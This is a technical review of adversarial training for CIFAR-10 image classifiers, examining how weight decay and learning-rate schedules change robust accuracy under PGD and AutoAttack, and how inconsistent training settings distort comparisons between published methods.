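# Weight decay, learning-rate schedules and robust accuracy in adversarial training

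## Adversarial training, weight decay and learning-rate schedules

In adversarial training, a neural network classifier learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a small limit, to make the network err. Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of altered test images that the network still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy depends heavily on routine training settings. For example, increasing weight decay from 2e-4 to 5e-4 can raise it by several percentage points while barely changing accuracy on unaltered images.

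Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero at every update, and two common strengths are 2e-4 (0.0002) and 5e-4. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained the same large network at both. At 2e-4 it classified 86.14% of unaltered test images correctly, and 52.08% after a standard attack. At 5e-4 the figures were 86.07% and 56.60%. Under a stricter set of attacks, the gain in robust accuracy was about 3.5 points. For comparison, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, raised the best published result without extra data by 3.46 points after training more than 150 robust models in search of better recipes. The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates at each stage of training, also matters, partly because robust accuracy often starts to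 fall soon after the schedule makes them smaller.

### The objective and the attack

The usual form of adversarial training (PGD-AT) comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put a maximisation inside a minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

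$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation that the attack adds to the image. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The condition under the maximum means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation limit. The inner problem is to find the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this change does little harm.

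Solving the inner problem exactly is out of the question for a deep network, and training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

For every pixel, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The sign function discards its size, so each pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The clip is the projection. Take a limit of 8/255 and a step of 2/255: a pixel that has already risen by 7/255 would go to 9/255, and the clip brings it back to 8/255. Ten steps could otherwise carry it 20/255, far outside the allowed region. (A further clip keeps the altered image within the valid range of pixel values.)

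For each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD and updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Each extra PGD step needs its own pass through the network, so adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

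### Data, networks and tests

Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The usual perturbation limit is 8/255, which means each colour value of each pixel may shift by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

The networks are mostly residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and about 11 million weights. The two numbers in the name of a Wide ResNet (WRN) give its depth and width multiplier, so WRN-28-10 is 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design. Gowal and colleagues count 36 million weights in WRN-28-10 and 186 million in WRN-34-20. Pang and colleagues used a WRN-34-10 in their comparison.

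A robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. PGD-10 and PGD-20 are PGD with 10 and 20 steps, but the step size and number of random restarts vary between papers. Pang and colleagues, for example, tested with ten steps of 2/255 and five restarts. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, trained with 7-step PGD, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Each robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the model.

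Sometimes the bound is very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiply all the scores that a network assigns to the classes by a large constant and every decision stays the same, but the network becomes so confident that the gradient of the loss can vanish in computer arithmetic. PGD then has nothing to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one difference of scores by another, so that the constant cancels:

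$$\frac{s_{\text{rival}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{rival}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The ratio turns positive once a wrong class wins.

Their AutoAttack (AA) combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a variant of the new loss to target each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries to the network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave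 a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. It is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 validation images per model. Weight decay acts on the size of the weights and so may change the scale of the scores, which is a good reason to use AutoAttack as well as PGD when comparing two values of weight decay.

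The main rival to PGD-AT is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts: images that the network misclassifies with no attack at all, and images that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each,

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

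where $f(x)$ is the network's output and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output on the perturbed image departs from the output on the clean one. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$; their $\lambda$ has nothing to do with weight decay.) Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lifted robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%. Here robustness has an obvious price in clean accuracy. The change of weight decay in Pang and colleagues' runs cost 0.07 points.

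### Weight decay in the update rule

Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which updates the weights after each batch. In the form that PyTorch's *SGD* optimiser implements, with the usual settings, the update is

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t-1}) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = \mu\, b_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma\, b_t$$

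with learning rate $\gamma$, weight decay $\lambda$ and momentum $\mu$, usually 0.9. The buffer $b$ carries a fading sum of past gradients from one step to the next. The term $\lambda\theta$ is exactly the gradient of a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ on the squared size of the weights, and *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) writes the training loss that way, as cross-entropy plus this L2 penalty.

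Weight decay is not always equivalent to an L2 penalty. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) uses the older definition of weight decay, which multiplies the weights by $(1-\lambda)$ at each step and does not change the loss. For plain SGD with learning rate $\gamma$, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda/\gamma$. No L2 penalty is equivalent to it for Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's past size. The division also applies to the penalty's gradient, so weights with large gradients receive too little decay. The paper's variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately from this division.

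A value of $\lambda$ therefore does not carry over from one optimiser to another. PyTorch's *AdamW* shrinks the weights by a fraction $\gamma\lambda$ per step, which is $10^{-5}$ at its defaults of $\gamma = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. SGD with learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9 and $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-4}$ shrinks them about fifty times faster, even though its $\lambda$ is twenty times smaller.

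### Learning-rate schedules

Work on adversarial training often uses one of three learning-rate schedules. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) compared these and others over 200 epochs (passes through the training images) in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their piecewise schedule starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and divides it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The cosine schedule falls smoothly from 0.1 to 0, following $\gamma(t) = 0.05\,(1+\cos(\pi t/200))$. The cyclic schedule rises linearly from 0 to 0.2 at epoch 80, then falls linearly back to 0.

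| Epoch | Piecewise | Cosine | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.167 |
| 150 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| 180 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 0.001 (end) | 0 | 0 |

The schedule also governs how hard weight decay pulls. Suppose that the loss gradient is zero, so that decay acts alone. Momentum applies each pull again at 0.9 of its strength, then at 0.81, and so on, which adds up to ten times the original pull. At learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 5e-4 the weights then shrink each step by a fraction of

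$$\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\mu} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.0005}{0.1} = 0.0005$$

With a batch size of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps. A weight decay of 5e-4 therefore shrinks the weights by about 18% per epoch, since $(1-0.0005)^{391} \approx 0.82$, and a weight decay of 2e-4 shrinks them by 7.5%. At these rates the weights halve in about 3.5 and 9 epochs, respectively. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the shrinkage falls to about 2% and 0.8% per epoch, and the halving times rise to 35 and 89 epochs.

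In real training the loss gradient is not zero, and it can push the weights away from zero while decay pulls them back. A lower learning rate scales down both effects equally, so it leaves the objective unchanged and slows the approach to any balance between them. But the schedule changes the total amount of decay, since at a fixed $\lambda$ the cumulative pull is proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all epochs. That sum is about 10.5 for the piecewise schedule, 10 for the cosine and 20 for the cyclic, so switching from piecewise to cyclic nearly doubles the pull at the same $\lambda$. Loshchilov and Hutter saw the same coupling in ordinary training. On a grid of learning rates and L2 strengths for SGD, the best combinations lay along a diagonal, and changing one setting alone could make results worse.

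### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

In ordinary deep learning, longer training usually does not harm test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that after a certain point, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, which they named robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, this point came shortly after the first learning-rate decay. In their main CIFAR-10 run, robust overfitting had lowered robust test accuracy by about eight points by the end, even as clean accuracy improved slightly. Robust overfitting appears only on images that the network has not seen. In "catastrophic overfitting", by contrast, a network trained on a one-step attack learns to resist only that attack, so a stronger attack exposes the problem even on the training images.

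Because of this fall in robust accuracy, one training run gives two quite different results. The best checkpoint is the saved network with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the final checkpoint is the network at the end (Rice and colleagues average the last five epochs). A setting that delays or softens the fall can greatly improve the final checkpoint while barely improving the best one, so a comparison of weight decay values or schedules has to state which checkpoint it uses.

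Robust accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so the highest of 200 test scores is partly luck. Choosing a checkpoint by that score also makes the test set a biased measure of the model. The remedy is to choose with a validation set, a group of images kept out of both training and the final test. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and early-stopped a ResNet-18 based on its robust accuracy on them. The chosen model had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set. The 0.2-point difference in that run is far smaller than the gain from early stopping. Gowal and colleagues also select on held-out images, using 1,024 of them and a 40-step PGD attack. Because adversarial training is noisier than ordinary training, they train two models for each setting and keep the better one.

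## The settings that published methods used

In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack ranking of published models, and in a second ranking built on an attack called RayS, Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT with early stopping was about as robust as almost every refinement of PGD-AT, including TRADES. Pang and colleagues found this odd for two reasons. The released TRADES code also stops early, cutting the learning rate at epoch 75 and ending training at epoch 76. And even without early stopping, Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT was much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-AT, although the algorithm was the same.

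Pang and colleagues looked for the explanation in the code. The TRADES program differed from Rice and colleagues' program in three details unrelated to the TRADES loss. TRADES used a weight decay of 2e-4, and Rice and colleagues used 5e-4. TRADES started each PGD attack from Gaussian noise, and Rice and colleagues started it from a point drawn uniformly from the allowed range. TRADES also crafted its perturbations with batch normalisation in eval mode, while Rice and colleagues used train mode. Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network using a mean and a variance. In train mode they compute both from the current batch and use them to update a running average, which the network uses at test time. In eval mode they use the running average without updating it.

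Pang and colleagues found that the two groups of settings can change robust accuracy by about five points, enough to reorder a ranking. Batch normalisation accounts for little of this. When they switched its mode on six network designs, accuracy under PGD-10 changed by at most 0.6 points, while eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Weight decay accounts for much more. TRADES retrained with a weight decay of 5e-4 returned to the top of the AutoAttack ranking for models without extra data.

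### Twenty-one recipes

Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods published between 2018 and 2020 from the papers or their code.

| Setting | Values (number of methods) |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1e-4 (4), 2e-4 (9), 5e-4 (8) |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 (3), 0.05 (1), 0.1 (14), 0.2 (1), 0.3 (1), rising from 0 to 0.2 (1) |
| Training length in epochs | 30 (1), 64 to 80 (3), 100 to 128 (8), 200 (8), 300 (1) |
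| Learning-rate schedule | piecewise (18), cosine (2), one cycle (1) |
| Batch size | 32 to 60 (4), 128 (11), 200 (1), 256 (5) |
| Early stopping of training | yes (2), no (19) |

The 18 methods with piecewise schedules use 14 different versions, with the first learning-rate cut anywhere from epoch 38 to epoch 150. Five methods use the most common version, which has 200 epochs and cuts at 100 and 150. Two later methods use Mądry and colleagues' full combination of learning rate 0.1, that schedule, batch size 128 and weight decay 2e-4, and no other two methods share all four settings. Pang and colleagues' own earlier method is among those with the lowest weight decay, 1e-4.

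The popularity of 2e-4 probably goes back to Mądry and colleagues, as Pang and colleagues infer. They note that 5e-4 was already common in deep learning generally, so the lower value needs a source within adversarial training. The code links they list support this inference. One of the two later methods that use Mądry and colleagues' full combination is in a repository with the same name as theirs, "cifar10_challenge", which suggests that its developers started from the original program and kept its settings.

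Weight decay varied fivefold across these methods, but its effect on the weights varied more because the learning rates differed too. Among the methods with a batch size of 128, one starts at a learning rate of 0.01 with weight decay 1e-4, and another starts at 0.2 with 5e-4. The pull of weight decay toward zero is proportional to the product of the two settings, so it is 100 times stronger in the second recipe. If both use momentum 0.9, decay alone would shrink the weights by about 0.4% over one epoch of CIFAR-10 (391 steps) in the first recipe and by about 32% in the second.

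An audit of this kind can show that methods trained under different conditions, but not how much any one condition affected the results, because the methods also differ in their losses, their attacks and sometimes their data. For example, two of the eight methods at 5e-4 are semi-supervised, meaning they also learn from unlabelled images. Comparing the average robust accuracy of the methods at 5e-4 with that of the methods at 2e-4 would therefore mix the effect of the extra images with that of weight decay. The audit also can't show whether an inconsistency made a new method look better or worse than it should. Pang and colleagues worried about both possibilities, including that a useful idea released with poor settings may look useless in a benchmark that runs the released model.

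### How large the gains of new methods are

Whether inconsistent settings matter depends on the size of the improvements that researchers are trying to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a good indication of that size in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, which compares several methods largely within one set-up. They trained at weight decay 5e-4 on the same 200-epoch piecewise schedule as Rice and colleagues, and chose the best checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, where the gain is the difference from PGD-AT at the best checkpoint.

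| Method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, final checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.38 | 51.94 | 45.87 | – |
| Weight averaging | 87.66 | 52.65 | 46.34 | 0.71 |
| TRADES | 84.23 | 52.76 | 45.62 | 0.82 |
| TE | 85.97 | 52.88 | 50.56 | 0.94 |
| AWP | 85.63 | 53.32 | 53.38 | 1.38 |
| KD+SWA | 87.45 | 53.59 | 53.55 | 1.65 |
| ReBAT | 85.25 | 54.78 | 54.80 | 2.84 |

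TE (temporal ensembling) penalises the network for departing from a running average of its own earlier predictions. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. KD+SWA combines knowledge distillation, in which the network learns to imitate previously trained networks, with a form of weight averaging. ReBAT is Wang and colleagues' own method.

The gains run from 0.7 to 2.8 points, all smaller than the 3.5 points that PGD-AT gained from the higher weight decay in Pang and colleagues' runs on the same type of network. If the two effects add up, testing ReBAT at 2e-4 against PGD-AT at 5e-4 would make ReBAT look about 0.6 points worse, while testing ReBAT at 5e-4 against PGD-AT at 2e-4 would more than double its apparent advantage.

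Combining techniques can produce gains of more than 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues raised ReBAT to 55.75%, 3.8 points above plain PGD-AT, by adding CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Gains also depend on the network. On the smaller PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, the same six methods gained between 0.6 and 3.6 points.

The choice of checkpoint changes the baseline far more. PGD-AT loses six points between its best and final checkpoints and AWP loses none, so AWP's gain over PGD-AT is 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 7.5 at the final one. Every PGD-AT run in this comparison used a weight decay of 5e-4, so that setting alone evidently does not prevent robust overfitting.

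The comparison is less uniform than it looks. Wang and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters for KD+SWA, TE and AWP, and copied MLCAT's score (54.65%) from its own paper. ReBAT also changes the schedule. On this network it divides the learning rate by 1.3 at each cut, while PGD-AT divides it by 10. The largest gain in the table is therefore partly due to a learning-rate setting that the baseline did not use.

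Gains are worth discussing only if they exceed the random variation between runs. Pang and colleagues trained their improved TRADES recipe on a WRN-34-10 with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.10 points under AutoAttack. The standard deviation was 0.24 points with a perturbation limit of 0.031, the value in the original TRADES code, which is slightly below 8/255. An advantage of 0.8 points is well above this variation, but the 0.27-point gap between AWP and KD+SWA barely exceeds it.

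A more recent comparison found gains of a similar size. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with each of several remedies for robust overfitting. They tested with adaptive auto attack, which is related to AutoAttack but chooses its starting points adaptively. PGD-AT reached 51.8% robust accuracy. TE added 1.0 points, self-adaptive training 1.1, and KD+SWA 1.7. Lee and colleagues' own method, which softens the training labels of the images that are hardest for the network, added 2.2 points, or 4.1 when combined with weight averaging.

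### Settings in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers are much more consistent on weight decay. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, used 5e-4 throughout, with a batch size of 128, momentum 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. So did Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*. In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues attributed their settings, including the 5e-4, to Mądry and colleagues, but Pang and colleagues list the weight decay in Mądry and colleagues' code as 2e-4.

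Published methods still use different schedules. Both of these papers train for 110 epochs with tenfold learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105 in their main experiments, and for 200 epochs with cuts at 100 and 150 when they compare themselves with the strongest published methods. Lee and colleagues also make their first cut at epoch 100. All of these schedules start with a long phase at a high learning rate. The 110-epoch and 200-epoch schedules apply nearly the same total weight decay, since their learning rates add up to 10.06 and 10.55 over the epochs. But robust overfitting has 100 epochs to develop after the first cut in the longer schedule and only ten in the shorter one, so their final checkpoints are not comparable.

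Wang and Liu, and later *Robust Alignment*, cite Pang and colleagues for the 110-epoch schedule. Pang and colleagues used that schedule as the default while they varied other settings. Their recommended baseline for CIFAR-10 consists of batch size 128, SGD with momentum, weight decay 5e-4, eval mode for batch normalisation during the attack, and a network with residual connections, with mild label smoothing and smooth activation functions as optional extras. It does not include a schedule. The weight decay that later papers adopted had performed best in a comparison, but the 110-epoch schedule had not been compared with alternatives.

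These few papers are not a full survey like the one from 2020, and *Robust Alignment* shares two authors with the 2025 paper. They do show that researchers' current treatment of baselines is mixed. In *Robust Alignment*, PGD-AT, TRADES and two other baselines use the common recipe, and each score is an average of three runs. The paper also varies the weight of the extra loss term for every method that has one, and finds that the best values for TRADES are close to the original 6. It does not vary weight decay or the schedule for each method. It takes the scores of most other competitors from earlier papers, and Wang and Liu likewise take theirs from original papers, later papers and their own reruns. Readers of such a table cannot tell which settings produced each number.

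Papers that use the same main settings can still report different baselines. Pang and colleagues and Wang and Liu both trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT for 110 epochs, at the same weight decay, learning rate and batch size. Pang and colleagues obtained 48.51% under AutoAttack, and Wang and Liu 46.74%. Wang and Liu's new loss term raised their result to 48.00%, which is still below Pang and colleagues' figure for plain PGD-AT. *Robust Alignment* reports the same clean and AutoAttack scores as Wang and Liu for its ResNet-18 baselines, to the second decimal, so the two papers evidently used the same runs. Its main method reaches 47.94%. The 1.8-point gap between the two PGD-AT results is several times the spread between random seeds, and its cause is unclear. Wang and Liu do not list some settings that could contribute, such as the mode of batch normalisation.

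Reruns of newer methods vary as well. On PreActResNet-18, ReBAT scored 51.13% under AutoAttack in its original paper and 50.72% in Wang and Liu's rerun. One possible reason is the learning-rate cut. The original divides the rate by 1.5 on this network, while Wang and Liu describe ReBAT's decay factor as 0.5, which would halve it. Their own extension of ReBAT scored 51.00%, between the two results. On WRN-34-10, the extension scored 54.97%, which they compared with the original paper's 54.78%. The 0.19-point gain is about the size of the noise between seeds, but clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points, and their stated aim was a better balance of clean and robust accuracy.

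## Experiments that change only weight decay

Pang and colleagues isolated the effect of weight decay by training the same networks with one recipe and changing only $\lambda$. They used PGD-AT on their default 110-epoch schedule, with a batch size of 128, an initial learning rate of 0.1, and batch normalisation in train mode during the attack. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 and also tested it with AutoAttack.

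### Three common values on two wide networks

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1e-4 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2e-4 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5e-4 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 1e-4 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2e-4 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5e-4 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

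Raising weight decay from 1e-4 to 5e-4 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points on the narrower network and 5.7 on the wider one. Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. Raising weight decay from 2e-4, the value in Mądry and colleagues' code, to 5e-4 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 and 4.2 points.

Few other changes in these experiments came close to the effect of weight decay. Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, added 0.3 to 1.2 points at a fixed weight decay. A WRN-34-10 with weight decay 5e-4 beat a WRN-34-20 with 2e-4 by more than three points. Pang and colleagues also kept weight decay at 5e-4 and tried six combinations of other settings on each network. These involved eval mode for batch normalisation, label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and Softplus, a smooth substitute for the ReLU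 activation function. The best combination gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10 and 0.4 on WRN-34-20.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of more than seven points from a slightly different weight decay, was measured with PGD-10. On WRN-34-10, the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy widened from 3.0 points at a weight decay of 1e-4 to 4.4 at 5e-4, and on WRN-34-20 it widened from 2.2 to 4.3. Between a fifth and a third of the PGD-10 gain from the larger weight decay therefore disappears under AutoAttack. Sweeps that report only PGD accuracy probably overstate the effect too.

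These three values are not enough to tell which weight decay is best, because each doubling added roughly 1.5 to 3 points under AutoAttack and the gain had not levelled off at 5e-4. Waiting until epoch 100 to cut the learning rate may also suit 5e-4 better than 1e-4. In the learning curves for WRN-34-10, the runs with lower weight decay learned faster at first, but their robust accuracy started to fall earlier. However, the lower values still trailed when Pang and colleagues cut the rate earlier for them.

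### TRADES, FastAT and FreeAT

Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other training methods: TRADES, FastAT and FreeAT. For TRADES they used two perturbation limits, 8/255 and the 0.031 used in the original code. FastAT and FreeAT are designed to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. FastAT replaces the multi-step attack with a single step from a random start. FreeAT trains on each batch several times in a row and uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. The table shows the effect of raising weight decay from 2e-4 to 5e-4, with everything else in each row held fixed.

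| Method and network | Limit | Batch norm mode | AutoAttack at 2e-4 | AutoAttack at 5e-4 | AutoAttack gain | PGD-10 gain | Clean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | train | 51.52 | 53.51 | 1.99 | 2.38 | +0.31 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | eval | 51.85 | 54.64 | 2.79 | 3.44 | +0.17 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | train | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 | 2.81 | −0.46 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | eval | 51.54 | 53.80 | 2.26 | 2.87 | +0.31 |
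| TRADES, WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | train | 51.18 | 54.22 | 3.04 | 3.54 | +1.37 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | eval | 50.59 | 54.39 | 3.80 | 4.70 | +0.95 |
| FastAT, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | train | 42.99 | 44.06 | 1.07 | 1.01 | +0.74 |
| FreeAT, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | train | 44.24 | 45.66 | 1.42 | 1.24 | +0.75 |

Pang and colleagues write that the change in weight decay improved TRADES by about four points under AutoAttack and by about one point on clean images. Only one of the six matched pairs, the WRN-34-20 in eval mode, shows gains of that size. Across the six pairs, the AutoAttack gains range from 2.0 to 3.8 points and average 2.8. Clean accuracy rises by 0.4 points on average and falls in one pair. Some of the clean figures are identical, which may be coincidence or a copying error. Both networks have 84.50% at a weight decay of 2e-4 in train mode, and the WRN-34-10 has 85.17% at both perturbation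 limits in eval mode. If the 84.50% for the wider network is an error, the largest clean gain in the table is wrong.

The WRN-34-20 had the largest AutoAttack gain, which also affected its ranking. With a weight decay of 5e-4, it led the list of methods without extra data by 0.65 points. With 2e-4, it scored 50.59%, more than two points below the lowest competing result that Pang and colleagues list at that perturbation limit.

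Raising weight decay from 2e-4 to 5e-4 gives a smaller gain when measured against the TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues released, which scores 53.08% in the AutoAttack ranking. Pang and colleagues' rerun with the same weight decay, batch normalisation mode and perturbation limit reached only 51.85%. Their 5e-4 version averaged 54.28% over five seeds, 2.4 points above their rerun but only 1.2 above the released model. The schedule may explain the difference between the two 2e-4 models. The released code stops at epoch 76, while Pang and colleagues' default recipe first cuts the learning rate at epoch 100, which gives a network with low weight decay longer to overfit. Part of the apparent weight decay effect could therefore come from how well the schedule fits each value.

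The gains for FastAT and FreeAT are much smaller, and clean accuracy rose by more than half as much as robust accuracy. FastAT ran for 15 epochs on a cyclic schedule that peaked at 0.2, so its learning rates sum to 1.5 over the epochs, compared with about 10 for the 110-epoch recipe. FreeAT ran for 24 epochs with a peak of 0.04 and four passes over each batch, which gives a sum of at most 1.9. At the same $\lambda$, the total pull of weight decay on the weights was therefore only about a fifth or less of that in the longer recipe. A value above 5e-4 might suit these short runs better, but Pang and colleagues did not test one.

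### Small steps around 5e-4

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied weight decay in much smaller steps in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. Their network, DS-Net, runs four kinds of block in parallel and learns how much each contributes. They trained a version with about 21 million parameters by PGD-AT at five values of weight decay. Their main recipe lasted 120 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 60 and 90 and a perturbation limit of 0.031.

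| Weight decay | PGD-20 accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3e-4 | 48.28 | 82.50 |
| 4e-4 | 49.69 | 85.00 |
| 5e-4 | 54.14 | 85.39 |
| 6e-4 | 52.67 | 84.06 |
| 7e-4 | 49.69 | 83.75 |

At face value, robust accuracy is more sensitive to weight decay here than in any of the other experiments. Raising weight decay by a quarter, from 4e-4 to 5e-4, added 4.5 points, and raising it by another two fifths, to 7e-4, removed that gain. Du and colleagues' main result on this network is that DS-Net beats a WRN-34-10 by 2.2 points under PGD-20, with both at 5e-4. At 4e-4 or 7e-4, DS-Net would fall below the WRN-34-10 trained at 5e-4.

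There is good reason to doubt that the peak is so narrow. Du and colleagues probably scored the sweep on about 1,280 images (ten batches of 128) instead of the full test set of 10,000. Nine of the ten accuracies match a whole number of images out of 1,280 to the second decimal (54.14%, for example, is 693 images), and only about one in eight would match by chance. The paper also states that they ran AutoAttack on a random eighth of the test set to save time. With 1,280 images, the sampling error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.4 points, so part of each jump may be due to chance.

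The choice of checkpoint may also sharpen the peak. Du and colleagues used the checkpoint from one epoch after the first learning-rate cut for every model, after checking on 1,000 held-out training images that this was a good place to stop. But Pang and colleagues' learning curves show that the best place to stop depends on weight decay, so using the same one throughout favours some values over others. The sweep also has no AutoAttack results. It does support 5e-4 as a better choice than 3e-4, since the difference between their results is about four times the sampling error of a single result.

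### A wide range, with and without extra data

Gowal and colleagues varied weight decay from zero to 5e-3 on a WRN-28-10 and found that robust accuracy changed much less. They trained for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and tested with the two gradient-based parts of AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. They also ran the sweep with 500,000 extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which a separate classifier had labelled.

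| Weight decay | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69 | 45.74 | 88.82 | 53.58 |
| 5e-5 | 84.95 | 49.34 | 90.98 | 56.31 |
| 1e-4 | 85.04 | 50.72 | 89.99 | 57.40 |
| 5e-4 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 1e-3 | 85.16 | 50.44 | 90.61 | 58.41 |
| 5e-3 | 79.47 | 47.61 | 86.60 | 55.10 |

Without extra data, robust accuracy stayed within 0.4 points as weight decay varied from 1e-4 to 1e-3. Robust accuracy fell by 5.1 points when weight decay was removed and by 3.2 points when it was raised to 5e-3. Clean accuracy fell further, by 6.2 and 5.4 points respectively. The common observation that weight decay barely affects clean accuracy is therefore true only within the usual range of values.

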